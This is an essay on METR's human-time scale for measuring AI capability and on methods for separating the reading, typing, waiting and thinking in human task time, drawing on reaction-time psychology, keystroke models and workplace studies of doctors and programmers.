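# Separating mechanical and cognitive components of human task time

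## Human working time as a measure of how hard a task is for AI

Researchers who compare AI systems with people often rank tasks by human time, which is how long a competent person needs to finish them. By this measure, a four-hour programming job is harder than a ten-minute one, and an AI system that completes the four-hour job is more capable than one that completes only the ten-minute job. Human time is easy to record and understand, but it combines time spent reading, typing, searching, waiting for programs and colleagues, and thinking. AI systems differ from people by different amounts in each of these.

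Suppose two office jobs each take an hour. A clerk copies a hundred customer records from an old database into a new one by typing a few fields from each into a form. A technician finds out why the new database loses some records every night. The clerk spends perhaps fifty minutes reading and typing, five waiting for pages to load, and five deciding what to do with records that don't fit the form. The technician spends ten minutes reading logs and typing commands, ten waiting for test runs to finish, and forty working out which of several explanations fits the logs.

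The two jobs take a person the same amount of time. It is less clear whether they are equally hard for an AI system, partly because "hard" can mean that the system takes a long time or that it fails. A program that enters all hundred records in two minutes but gets three of them wrong is very fast, but it has failed if the job requires every record to be right.

### How METR builds its scale

The best-known scale of this kind comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests what AI systems can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the scale's central quantity, the time horizon. This is the human working time at which an AI system's chance of success, estimated from a fitted curve, equals a stated level, usually 50%. The shortest tasks in the paper take people seconds, such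 as picking out the shell script from four file names. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, writing a script that converts data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and speeding up a program for testing trading strategies with custom graphics-chip code takes eight hours.

METR times professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, as they attempt the tasks. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. Each task typically gets about four attempts, according to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. METR discards the failures and takes the geometric mean of the successful times (the nth root of the product of n times). Three people who finish in 30, 60 and 120 minutes have a geometric mean of 60 minutes and an ordinary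 average of 70. METR researcher David Rein said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, that METR uses the geometric mean so that the few people who take far longer than the rest don't dominate the estimate.

Dropping the failures excludes nearly half the attempts at the longer tasks in the 2025 paper, where only 286 of 558 succeeded. Rein defended the practice by arguing that people fail for reasons unrelated to the task, such as getting bored, not knowing a particular tool, or quitting early to move on to a task that will earn them a bonus. Still, a person who gives up after five hours has shown that the task can take more than five hours, and the published time leaves that out.

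METR had no usable timing for 29% of the 228 tasks in the suite Nguyen and Fithian analysed, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate instead. Long tasks, which matter most for the newest systems, lack a measured time more often than short ones, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), which Cotra wrote after joining METR.

The AI system then attempts every task several times, and a scoring program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

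$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

Here p is the system's chance of success, t is the task's human time, and h and β are numbers fitted for each AI system. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The number β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses logarithms, the change in the odds of success between two task times depends on their ratio. Going from ten minutes to twenty lowers the odds by the same factor as going from four hours to eight.

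Kwa and colleagues estimated h at about 110 minutes for o3, a 2025 OpenAI model. They found that horizons at 80% success were roughly a fifth as long as those at 50%, which corresponds to a β of about 0.86 with natural logarithms. With these values, the curve gives o3 an 80% chance of success on a 22-minute task, 63% on a one-hour task, and 22% on an eight-hour task.

The formula assigns the same 63% to the clerk's hour and the technician's hour because human time is its only input. The curve therefore describes only an average over tasks of the same length, which can hide large differences between them. METR's measurements page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives an example. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had results that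 varied from run to run on the rest.

### Current horizons and their limits

METR's newest measurements date from 20 November 2026, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the scale in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing the news site The Information, that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week. It also reports that the length of task the best models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

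"About a work week" is a round figure, and the earlier measurements had wide margins of error. For Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, METR reported a horizon of four hours and 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from one hour and 49 minutes to 20 hours and 25 minutes. Thomas Kwa, writing for METR on the limits of the method, said he did not know whether the true value was three and a half hours or six and a half. The horizon for Opus 4.5's successor, Opus 4.6, was measured at about 12 hours, and Cotra gives an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

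The intervals widened because the suite had fewer and fewer tasks that the systems still failed. METR enlarged the suite in January 2026, raising the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). Within weeks, METR described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated in a progress report (METR, 2026). In May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite. The November update added tasks with much longer estimated human times, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

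*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, included uncertainty about the human times when estimating the horizons, which widened the intervals around them by 14%. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If the recorded times were all too high or too low by as much as one person typically differs from another, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, so the trend is much more robust to these errors than any single horizon.

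The suite consists mainly of software, machine-learning and security tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and horizons can be very different for other kinds of task. Kwa reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require operating a computer by looking at the screen. The November update also included tasks that call for judgment, such as designing a new test for AI systems. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful, though Newsroom America reports that newer models such as Opus 5.5 have moved from clearly below METR's bar to "borderline above" it within a year.

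The people METR times are also new to the work. When Kwa and colleagues gave outside contractors real issues from METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained that code. The AI systems' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times but lower than the maintainers' times would predict. Presumably the contractors spent much of the extra time reading code that the maintainers already knew. If so, the choice of person affects how the time is spent as well as how long the task takes.

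A horizon of five hours refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the AI system works. On tasks that they complete, AI agents are typically several times faster than people. METR attributes this mostly to agents needing fewer steps, since an agent can often write a program in one go where a person writes and revises, and it has to look up less. The logistic curve does not include the agent's speed, so an agent that needs three minutes and an agent that needs three days get the same horizon if they succeed on the same tasks.

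### Why METR chose time

AI systems of 2025 could solve mathematics olympiad problems that very few people can solve, yet they struggled with chores not much harder than booking a flight. Rein told AXRP that METR wanted to capture this contrast. Existing tests already ranked questions by how much expertise they demand. METR wanted to factor expertise out, so it timed only people who had the relevant training and succeeded at the task. Rein suggested that what remains is closer to the number of actions a task requires. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which announced the method, bases the choice on a similar observation, that AI agents seemed to struggle more with stringing many actions together than with any single step.

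Daniel Filan, the host of the podcast, objected that multiplying 67 by 34 by hand and solving a simple differential equation both take about a couple of minutes for people who know how, yet the equation seems harder in some way. Rein accepted the example and replied that leaving out this kind of difficulty was deliberate. He also called the number of actions a "mushy" notion and said that METR had by no means tried every other measure before settling on time. In his view, asking people to rate difficulty or counting how many of them succeed would mostly measure expertise again. Ratings of how "messy" a task is do help to predict AI failure, but people disagree widely about what counts as messy.

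The clerk performs many hundreds of actions in the hour and the technician perhaps thirty, which is evidence against the idea that time tracks the number of actions. METR partly addresses this by counting something as one task only if it can't be trivially split into independent pieces. Under this rule, a thousand one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times, and the clerk's job would be a 36-second task done a hundred times. The rule keeps pure copying out of the suite, but it doesn't remove copying from jobs that can't be split this way, such as a repair in which the technician must also re-enter forty settings by hand.

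In a March 2026 note on its statistical assumptions, METR (2026) said it had not yet thoroughly explored a model that lets human time differ from AI difficulty (how hard a task is for AI systems, judged by which of them succeed at it). Nguyen and Fithian have since fitted such a model and found that AI difficulty is almost flat for tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes. A changing mix of activities might contribute to this pattern. Their data include one human time for each task, with no breakdown of that time.

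### Mechanical, waiting and deliberation time

Human task time can be divided into mechanical, waiting and deliberation time. Mechanical time is spent taking in or putting out content by reading, typing, searching or operating software, as when a payroll clerk keys hours from paper timesheets into a spreadsheet. Waiting time is when the person can only wait for a program, an experiment or another person. A hospital doctor who cannot choose a drug until the laboratory returns a blood result is spending waiting time on that decision. Deliberation time is spent working out what is true or what to do, as when a solicitor who has read all the papers in a dispute spends half an hour deciding whether the client should settle.

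Active time is human time minus waiting time. A task's time composition is how its human time divides among mechanical work, waiting and deliberation. For the clerk with the hundred records, it is 83% mechanical, 8% waiting and 8% deliberation. For the technician, it is 17% mechanical, 17% waiting and 67% deliberation.

Percentages like these are less precise than they look. The doctor may see another patient while the laboratory works, but time still passes on the first case, so whoever calculates the percentages has to decide whether to count elapsed time or hours of labour. Separating mechanical time from deliberation is even harder. A lawyer who spends three hours reading a 16,000-word supply contract is also judging whether the cap on liability in one clause limits the promise to cover losses in another. An observer with a stopwatch would record all three hours as mechanical time.

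Another way to estimate the mechanical share is to calculate how long the same lawyer would need to read 16,000 words with no question to answer. At 240 words a minute, that takes 67 minutes, which leaves an hour and 53 minutes for deliberation. The mechanical share drops from 100% to 37%, though the lawyer's work is the same. Even the 37% figure is doubtful, because it assumes that the lawyer makes no judgments during the 67 minutes, and an experienced lawyer may spot the conflict between the clauses while reading at full speed. The technician's hour has the same problem, because a log file was open on the screen for much of the forty minutes of "thinking".

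## Methods for separating physical operations from thinking in human time

Timing a lawyer's review of a contract doesn't show when the lawyer stops reading and starts judging. Psychologists have worked on smaller versions of this problem since the 1860s, beginning with reactions that take a fraction of a second. The methods become less precise as tasks get longer, because the most precise ones need people to repeat the same small task many times, which isn't practical for a task like repairing a database.

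### Choices that take about a second

In 1868 the Dutch physiologist Franciscus Donders estimated how long a mental operation takes by subtracting one reaction time from another. In his simplest task, a person gives the same response to every signal. In a harder task, the person responds to one signal and ignores the others, which requires telling them apart. In the hardest task, each signal has its own response, so the person must also choose what to do. Suppose the average times are 200, 240 and 290 milliseconds. By subtraction, telling the signals apart takes 40 milliseconds and choosing a response takes another 50.

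The subtraction works only if the extra operation leaves everything else unchanged, an assumption psychologists call pure insertion. This assumption can easily fail, because a person can prepare the finger movement in advance only when there is one possible response. Some of the 50 milliseconds may therefore come from slower movement, which the subtraction counts as thinking.

In 1969, the psychologist Saul Sternberg published an alternative, the additive-factors method, which makes some operations harder without adding or removing any. Suppose people memorise a short list of digits and then judge whether a digit on a screen was on it. The experimenter can blur the digit, lengthen the list, or do both. If blurring adds 60 milliseconds to the response time, a longer list adds 80, and both together add 140, the two changes probably affect separate stages, such as seeing the digit and searching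 memory. If both together add 200, they probably affect the same stage.

This reasoning requires the stages to run one after another. Each change must also affect only how long its stage takes, without changing the result it passes to the next stage. Even when both conditions hold, the method shows only that seeing and searching are separate. It doesn't show how much of the response time each one takes.

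Roger Ratcliff's diffusion model, published in 1978, estimates how much of a response time is spent deciding, using people's errors as well as their times. In the model, a person choosing between two answers collects noisy evidence until there is enough for one of them. *A practical introduction to using the drift diffusion model of decision-making* divides the response time into taking in the signal, deciding, and making the movement. Analysts usually combine the first and last of these into a single "non-decision time".

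Three quantities determine the decision. The drift, A, is the average rate at which evidence for the right answer builds up. The noise, c, is how much the evidence fluctuates around that average. The threshold, z, is how much evidence the person needs, in either direction, before answering. For the simplest version of the model, *Strategically managing learning during perceptual decision making* gives formulas equivalent to these for the error rate (ER) and the mean decision time (DT):

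$$ER = \frac{1}{1 + e^{2Az/c^2}}, \qquad DT = \frac{z}{A}\tanh\!\left(\frac{Az}{c^2}\right)$$

*The EZ diffusion model provides a powerful test of simple empirical effects* (van Ravenzwaaij, Donkin and Vandekerckhove, 2016) uses typical values from earlier experiments: a drift of 0.223, a threshold of 0.0625 and a non-decision time of 0.435 seconds. With the conventional noise level of 0.1, the formulas give an error rate of about 6% and a decision time of 0.25 seconds, which is 36% of the total response time of 0.68 seconds.

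The formulas also show that a longer decision time can come from a more careful person or a harder problem. If the person becomes more careful and raises the threshold by half, decision time rises to 0.41 seconds and errors fall to 1.5%. If the signal becomes less clear and the drift halves, decision time rises to 0.34 seconds and errors rise to 20%. Decision time alone therefore doesn't distinguish the two causes.

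A short deliberation also does not always mean that a problem is easy. *A comparative study of drift diffusion and linear ballistic accumulator models* gives a formula for the decision time that yields the most correct answers per minute. A person who follows this formula and gets 1% of answers wrong spends about 4% as long deciding as on the rest of each trial. This rises to 19% when 20% of answers are wrong, but falls to 5% when 45% are wrong, because more thought would hardly improve on guessing and the person does better to move on.

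Fitting the simplest version of the model requires only the share of correct answers and the mean and variance of the response times, but these must come from many trials. The experiments that van Ravenzwaaij and colleagues simulated had 50 to 200 trials per person. Researchers mostly use the model for very fast choices between two answers, although *Performance-contingent reward increases the use of congruent distracting information* cites an application to a task that took several seconds per trial. METR's tasks typically get about four attempts each, which is far too few for this kind of analysis, and an eight-hour programming job is not a choice between two answers.

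### Routine computer work

Stuart Card, Thomas Moran and Allen Newell introduced the keystroke-level model in 1980 for tasks that take a few seconds to a few minutes. An analyst lists every action a practised user needs for a routine computer task, looks up a standard time for each, and adds up the times. The table below uses the recommended times from *Using the Keystroke-Level Model to Estimate Execution Times* (Kieras, 1993).

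In the example, a user with both hands on the keyboard decides to change "their" to "there", moves one hand to the mouse, finds the word, points to it and double-clicks. The user then moves the hand back, types the five letters of the new word over the old one, and checks the result.

| Operation | Standard time (seconds) | Number in the example | Total (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing a key | 0.28 | 5 | 1.4 |
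| Pointing with the mouse | 1.1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Pressing or releasing the mouse button | 0.1 | 4 | 0.4 |
| Moving a hand between keyboard and mouse | 0.4 | 2 | 0.8 |
| Mental preparation | 1.2 | 3 | 3.6 |
| Waiting for the system | Depends on the system | 0 | 0 |
| **Whole task** | | | **7.3** |

The three mental operations are deciding to make the change, finding the word and checking the result. Together they take 3.6 of the 7.3 seconds, so the mental share is 49%.

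That figure depends heavily on who is editing. Kieras gives 0.12 seconds per key for an expert typist. At that speed the task takes 6.5 seconds and the mental share rises to 55%, although the user does no more thinking than before. A user experienced with the program may find the word while reaching for the mouse and skip the check, which leaves only one mental operation. With the same hand movements and the original typing speed, the task then takes 4.9 seconds and the mental share is 24%.

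Kieras calls the number and position of the mental operations the hardest part of using the model. His own example is dragging a file to the trash on a Macintosh, which takes 3.5 seconds of movement. He gives a new user seven mental operations, for deciding, finding things and checking every step, and an experienced user two. By his standard times, thinking takes up 71% of the new user's time and 41% of the experienced user's. (These shares come from adding up the operations he lists. The total he prints for the new user is 0.7 seconds higher.)

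The 1.2 seconds covers only routine pauses, such as remembering a file name. Kieras excludes lengthy problem-solving. If a task includes any, he suggests imagining that the user has already worked out the answers and has them on a yellow pad beside the keyboard. The model then estimates how long the user takes to enter them. This is close to an estimate of mechanical time, so deliberation has to be measured another way. For the technician with the faulty database, the keystroke-level model can estimate little more than the time to type the fix.

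### Time and difficulty on test questions

Exam designers need to separate a different pair of factors, how long a question takes and how hard it is. *Conceptual Issues in Response-Time Modeling* (van der Linden, 2009) illustrates the difference with two sums, 375 + 229 and a longer one that also includes 58 and 79. The longer sum takes more time because it has more steps, but anyone who can do the shorter one can almost certainly do it too. A person who needs 13 seconds for the longer sum may be working faster than someone who needs 9 seconds for the shorter one.

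His lognormal model, which van der Linden, in *A lognormal model for response times on test items* (2006), had applied to data from a US military aptitude test, keeps the two quantities apart. The time T that person j takes on question i follows

$$\ln T_{ij} = \beta_i - \tau_j + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

where β is the question's time intensity, meaning how much work it requires, τ is the person's speed, and ε is random variation. If a question takes 60 seconds at average speed, someone who works one and a half times as fast needs about 40. A second model gives the chance of a correct answer from the question's difficulty and the person's ability. Time intensity thus describes the effect of a question on response times, and difficulty describes its effect on right and wrong answers. Nothing in the equations forces the two to agree.

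METR's task times are closer to time intensities than to difficulties. METR takes the geometric mean of the times, which amounts to averaging their logarithms. In van der Linden's model, this average estimates a task's time intensity minus the average speed of the people who did it. Times for different tasks are then comparable only if the people who did them were about equally fast. This condition is hard to meet, given how much longer contractors took than maintainers on METR's own code. Van der Linden's model also uses the times of people who answered wrongly, which METR discards.

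How closely time intensity and difficulty agree is something researchers can measure. Van der Linden collected results from several exams, and four of them reported both of these correlations:

| Test | Correlation of difficulty with time intensity | Correlation of ability with speed |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, US military aptitude test | 0.65 | 0.04 |
| Dutch as a foreign language | 0.51 | 0.25 |
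| US accountants' licensing exam | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Quantitative section of the GMAT, a business-school entrance exam | −0.33 | −0.25 |

Harder questions usually take longer, but the correlation is often weak. The squared correlation between difficulty and time intensity, which is the share of variation they have in common, is 42% for the arithmetic test and 9% for the accountants' exam. On the GMAT, harder questions tended to take less time. Van der Linden doesn't explain this, but people may have given up early on questions they couldn't do, which would be consistent with the diffusion model.

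The correlation between speed and ability is even weaker, and it can be positive or negative. Van der Linden explains this by saying that able people manage their time better, speeding up when the limit is tight and slowing down when they have time to spare.

These correlations concern difficulty for people, so they don't show how well human time tracks difficulty for AI. But they show that time is a doubtful proxy for difficulty even when the same people supply both measurements and the questions are short and from a single subject. The model that Nguyen and Fithian fitted to METR's data makes a similar separation for AI systems.

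Time intensity is also a single number, so a question with a long passage to read can have the same value as one that needs a long chain of reasoning. Van der Linden warns that the model has trouble with reading-comprehension tests, where several questions share a passage. Some people read the whole passage carefully first, while others go back and forth between it and the questions. People can make many more such choices in work that lasts for hours.

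### Tasks that take minutes or hours

For longer work, researchers mostly have to observe what people do. The easiest way is to use a keystroke log, which records every key and when the person pressed it. The analyst then chooses a threshold and counts shorter gaps between keys as typing and longer gaps as pauses. The choice of threshold can greatly change the measured pause time. Suppose that in one hour of work, gaps of under two seconds add up to 20 minutes, gaps of two to 30 seconds add up to 15 minutes, and longer gaps add up to 25 minutes. The measured pause time is then 40 minutes with a two-second threshold and 25 minutes with a 30-second threshold.

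A further threshold has to separate pauses from absences. Whiteside, Archer and colleagues, who logged people's work in two text-editing systems, counted every gap of more than 150 seconds as a break. By that rule, breaks took up 127 of the 212 person-hours they logged in one of the systems. Many of these people had no doubt gone to a meeting or to lunch, but the rule would also count as a break the three minutes a technician spends studying a log file to find a fault.

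In the remaining pauses, reading, waiting and thinking look the same in the log. Waiting is the easiest to identify, because the computer can also record when a program started and finished. The analyst still has to check that the person was waiting, since they may have done something else during a test run, such as writing an email.

A screen recording contains more information. An observer labels each stretch of it as reading, typing, searching, waiting or thinking. Robertson, McCracken and Newell (1981), in *Experimental Evaluation of the ZOG Frame Editor*, combined an early version of this method with a log. They filmed five computer scientists making marked corrections to documents, with the screen text and a clock superimposed on the picture. The editing program recorded every command and its time.

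From the film and the log, Robertson and colleagues split the task time three ways. System delays were one part. Acquisition was the time users spent looking at the manuscript or the screen to find out what to change next, and execution was the time they spent finding the text and changing it. The researchers then applied the keystroke-level model to execution, with 1.35 seconds of mental preparation for each command that earlier actions hadn't already determined. This accounted for most of the actual time. (They left out one of the five users, who behaved unlike the others.)

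The recording shows fairly exactly when a user was looking at the manuscript. It doesn't show whether the user was reading a correction or working out how to make it, so acquisition time includes both. This hardly matters in a simple editing exercise, because the red marks on the page show what to change, but it would matter a lot for the lawyer with the contract.

Think-aloud protocols are an attempt to fill this gap. The person says whatever comes to mind while working, and an analyst matches the words to the recording. If the lawyer says "so the cap in clause 12 applies to this too", the analyst has grounds to label that minute as deliberation. But talking takes time and may change how people work, so the total may no longer be a good estimate of human time. People may also fall silent when the problem takes all their attention, which would leave gaps in the record where the thinking is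 hardest.

An analyst can also skip the observation and calculate a human time from known rates. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ACAPTCHA*, did this for a test that is meant to admit AI agents to a website and keep people out. Each of its three rounds presents a dense technical story and a question with a short answer, and allows 15 seconds, which should be far too little for a person. To show that it is, they wrote the minimum human time per round as

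$$T_{\text{human}} \ge \frac{L}{R_{\text{read}}} + T_{\text{decide}} + \frac{A}{R_{\text{type}}}$$

Here L is the length of the story and A is the length of the answer, both in tokens, the units in which language models process text (about three quarters of an English word each). The reading rate is 5 tokens per second, the typing rate is 0.9 tokens per second, and a decision takes 0.35 seconds. For the average story of 682 tokens and an answer of 10 tokens, reading takes 136 seconds and typing takes 11 seconds. The total, including the decision, is 148 seconds.

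The 148 seconds is a rough estimate of typical mechanical time, not a strict lower bound as Xu and colleagues call it. It applies to a story of average length, and the same formula gives 82 seconds for the shortest story in their collection. The reading rate is roughly that of an average silent reader, so fast readers can beat it, as can anyone who reads the question first and scans the story for the answer. Xu and colleagues describe the typing rate, about 40 words a minute, as expert, but Kieras lists it for an average typist who isn't a secretary. Shorter stories, faster reading and faster typing still don't bring a person anywhere near 15 seconds, so the test may well keep people out.

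The human times in the evaluation come from 500 simulated attempts, not from people taking the test. The simulation used a slower reading rate for technical prose and added time for reasoning and re-reading. The median time was about 250 seconds. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the rates describe isolated stages of human performance, and that a trial with people would make the estimate more reliable.

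The agent's times were measured rather than simulated. Claude Code, running Anthropic's Opus 4.6 model, took a median of 7.1 seconds per round. Twenty sessions of three rounds would have produced 60 rounds, but only 47 took place because wrong answers ended some sessions early. An early end removes at most two rounds, so at least seven sessions stopped before the last round. The simulation has no human error rate for comparison.

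### People think while they read and type

The simulated times in aCAPTCHA illustrate a problem with all these methods, which is that the mechanical share depends on how much of the reading time counts as mechanical. With mid-range values, a simulated person reads for 224 seconds, types for 11, and spends 15 on reasoning and re-reading. If all the reading is mechanical, the mechanical share is 94%. But the simulated person reads at 3.3 tokens per second, instead of the ordinary 5, because technical prose takes effort to understand. At the ordinary rate, reading the same story would take 148 seconds. If the other 76 seconds are comprehension, the mechanical share drops to 64%.

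People can also think while they move. The psychologist Arthur Jensen built a device meant to separate deciding from moving. A person holds down a home button, releases it when a light comes on, and presses the button next to that light. The time before the release was meant to measure the decision, and the time after it the movement. However, people can release the home button before they have decided and finish deciding as they move. Thinking and moving can therefore overlap even within a second, and surely also in tasks that take an hour.

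*Project Ernestine* (Gray, John and Atwood, 1993) shows how wrong a calculation can be when it ignores overlap. The telephone company NYNEX was considering new workstations for the operators who connected collect calls and billed calls to customers' cards. The new design saved at least one keystroke on most types of call and filled the screen 0.88 seconds sooner. Subtracting that time, plus 0.28 seconds for each keystroke saved, predicted that the average call would be 18.6% shorter. NYNEX then ran a four-month trial with real customers. After a month of learning, calls on the new workstations were 3.4% longer than on the old ones.

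The prediction failed because operators talk, listen and type at the same time. Most keystrokes happened while the operator or the customer was speaking, so removing them saved no time. On one type of call, the new procedure removed two keystrokes from the beginning, where they had not lengthened the call, and added one at the end, where it did because the operator had nothing else to do. The new screen also took about half a second longer to show its first line, which the operator needed before greeting the customer.

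Gray and colleagues had separately modelled each type of call as a network of operations, some of them in parallel. They added up only the operations on the critical path, the chain that determines when the call can end. The model predicted that calls would be 0.63 seconds longer on the new workstations, and in the trial they were 0.65 seconds longer. The match was this close partly because errors cancelled out. The predicted length was off by more than 20% for eight of the 15 types of call, though the model got the direction of the change right for 12 of the 15. In the model, keying made up an average of 6% of the critical path on the old workstations, so even instant typing would have shortened calls by at most 6% on average.

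The telephone operators were doing routine work and rarely had to puzzle anything out. A similar calculation applies to harder work. Let M be all the time in which a person reads, types or searches, D all the time in which the person deliberates, and O the time in which both happen at once. Active time is then

$$T = M + D - O$$

Suppose a translator takes an hour over a difficult page, spending 40 minutes reading or typing and 40 minutes choosing words, so that the two overlap for 20 minutes. The mechanical share is 67% if it includes the overlap and 33% if it doesn't. A translator who could read and type instantly, but thought at the same speed, would save 20 minutes rather than 40. An honest report would give the range from 33% to 67%, or list the overlap as a third category, because a single percentage doesn't show how the overlap was counted.

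None of the methods for long tasks measures O directly. Donders's subtraction might help if researchers applied it on a larger scale. One group would do the task as usual, and a comparable group would get the solution in advance, as if on Kieras's yellow pad. In the translator example, the second group would copy out a finished translation in about 40 minutes if they read and typed as much as the first. The 20-minute difference between the groups would be the time that thinking adds beyond reading and typing.

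This subtraction again relies on Donders's assumption that removing one operation leaves the others unchanged, which is much less plausible for long tasks. A technician who already knows which setting is wrong doesn't read the log files. If another technician spends ten minutes reading them to find the problem, the subtraction counts those ten minutes as thinking. That may be the better label, since the technician read the files only to work out what was wrong.

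## How much working time goes to reading, typing, searching, waiting and thinking

Most studies of people at work record what was on the screen, so they would count the technician's ten minutes with the log files as reading, regardless of what the technician was trying to find out. Their percentages are still useful because they set upper limits on some of the components. Medicine and programming both have detailed records of this kind.

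### Doctors' time in patient records

J. Marc Overhage and David McCallie, of the health-record company Cerner, added up how long US doctors spent on 13 functions of the company's software in 2018. The sample included about 155,000 doctors and 100 million patient visits in 417 health systems, according to Physician's Weekly. Rapaport reports that the data covered every keystroke, mouse click and second.

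Doctors actively used electronic health records for an average of 16 minutes and 14 seconds per visit, according to Healio's *Physicians spend 16 minutes using EHR for each patient encounter* (2020). They spent 33% of that time on chart review (reading earlier notes and test results), 24% on documentation, and 17% on ordering things like lab tests. Other functions took up about a quarter of the time.

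Each of these functions mixes mechanical work with deliberation. Suppose a patient complains of dizziness. During chart review, the doctor opens the list of medicines, notices a new blood-pressure drug, checks when the patient started taking it, and concludes that the dose is too high. The doctor then picks a lower dose and clicks on it, which counts as ordering, and writes a note about the likely cause, which counts as documentation.

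We can estimate how much documentation time is spent typing. The average visit includes three minutes and 51 seconds of documentation. If the doctor presses 400 keys in that time, to take an example, Kieras's standard time per key puts the typing at 112 seconds, or 48% of the total. His time per key for an expert typist puts it at 48 seconds, or 21%. The rest would go to choosing from menus, rereading, and working out what to write. An analyst with keystroke data could replace the 400 with the real number.

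Chart review is harder to divide, because a log of keys and clicks doesn't show which words the doctor read. In five minutes and 22 seconds, a doctor reading 240 words a minute might read almost 1,300 words without stopping, or read 300 and spend the other four minutes comparing two test results. Overhage told Fierce Healthcare that he considers chart review time well spent, which suggests he sees it as part of the medical work rather than clerical overhead.

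The 16 minutes also leave out much of the visit, such as the time a doctor spends examining the patient, and any wait for test results.

2 Minute Medicine's *Significant portion of ambulatory care time is spent on electronic health records* describes an earlier study that used observers, who can also time what happens away from the screen. Medical students with timing software followed 57 doctors in family medicine, internal medicine, cardiology and orthopaedics at 16 practices in four states, and doctors also kept diaries. The doctors spent about two hours on electronic records for every hour of direct patient care.

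If the same ratio held for the doctors in the Cerner data, records would take up two thirds of the combined time, and chart review, which took 33% of record time, would take up 22% of the combined time. The 22% is rough because the two studies may have defined record time differently. Still, an activity's share of computer time can be much higher than its share of the job.

Medical Xpress (2020) reports that the time doctors spent in the records varied widely within each specialty, but that the share spent on each function was similar across specialties. Internists averaged 18 minutes and 19 seconds per visit, and family doctors averaged 15 minutes and 52 seconds. All of the doctors used Cerner's software, so some of the similarity may come from its screens and menus. Cerner also had an interest in how the results looked, but this is more of a concern for the total time than for the shares.

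### Programmers' time

In *Measuring Program Comprehension*, Xia, Bao and colleagues (2018) tracked 78 professional developers at two Chinese IT companies for two weeks, a total of 3,148 working hours. Their program recorded mouse and keyboard activity in programming tools, web browsers and document editors. On average, the developers spent 58% of their time on comprehension, 24% on navigation, 5% on editing and 13% on other things.

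The 58% depends on how Xia and colleagues classified pauses. They grouped keystrokes and mouse actions less than a second apart into bursts, classified each burst by what the developer was doing, and counted nearly every pause of between one second and five minutes as comprehension. A developer who types a line, stops for four seconds and types another line therefore adds four seconds to comprehension, which helps explain why editing is only 5%. Comprehension also includes some waiting, such as three minutes spent watching a program compile.

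To check their program, Xia and colleagues had two developers each go through four hours of video and say what they had been doing. The program's percentages were within a quarter of a percentage point of the developers' own, which is good evidence that it can identify what developers would call comprehension. But the check did not divide comprehension into reading and thinking. Both developers also spent about 14% or 15% of their time editing, nearly three times the group average.

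Comprehension also covers very different activities. Xia and colleagues examined 200 sessions in which developers had spent more than 20 minutes on comprehension. In 83 of them, it took that long partly because the developer had to reword web searches and look through the results, which is largely mechanical. In another case, a developer spent more than two hours on a requirements document whose rules for transferring funds were too short and unclear. Reading a few short rules takes far less than two hours, so most of that time was probably deliberation.

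Earlier estimates of the share of time spent on comprehension ranged from 35%, for ten people doing set debugging tasks, to 70%, in a study that got most of its data from three PhD students. Estimates of the time spent writing code vary even more. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) cites figures of 11% of the working week for 484 Microsoft developers, 16% in two other surveys, and more than 60% when "coding" includes debugging and refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does). These figures can all be right, because they are based on different definitions and some are shares of the whole week, including meetings.

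The most detailed labels of working time come from a randomized trial by METR, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). In the trial, 16 developers completed 246 tasks, averaging about two hours each, in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or prohibit AI tools. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, although the developers believed it had made them faster.

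Becker and colleagues labelled screen recordings in steps of about ten seconds. They distinguished writing code, testing, reading or searching, managing the software environment, prompting an AI, waiting for it, reviewing its output, and being idle or doing something else. They divided these into 27 narrower categories. After they removed unsuitable recordings, 74 remained, totalling 84 hours.

In the 44 recordings with AI allowed, developers spent about 4% of their time waiting for AI output and 9% reviewing and cleaning it up, or about five and eleven minutes of a two-hour task. Compared with developers without AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and reading or searching, and were idle for a somewhat larger share.

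"Idle" here means that nothing happened on the screen. The developer may have been thinking about the design of a function or looking at a phone. Domenic Denicola, a participant, wrote that he didn't get distracted easily because he knew someone would watch the recordings. Becker and colleagues left out recordings whose length differed by more than 20% from the time the developer reported, which probably removed some long breaks. Both facts make it more likely that part of the remaining idle time was thinking, though the recordings can't show how much.

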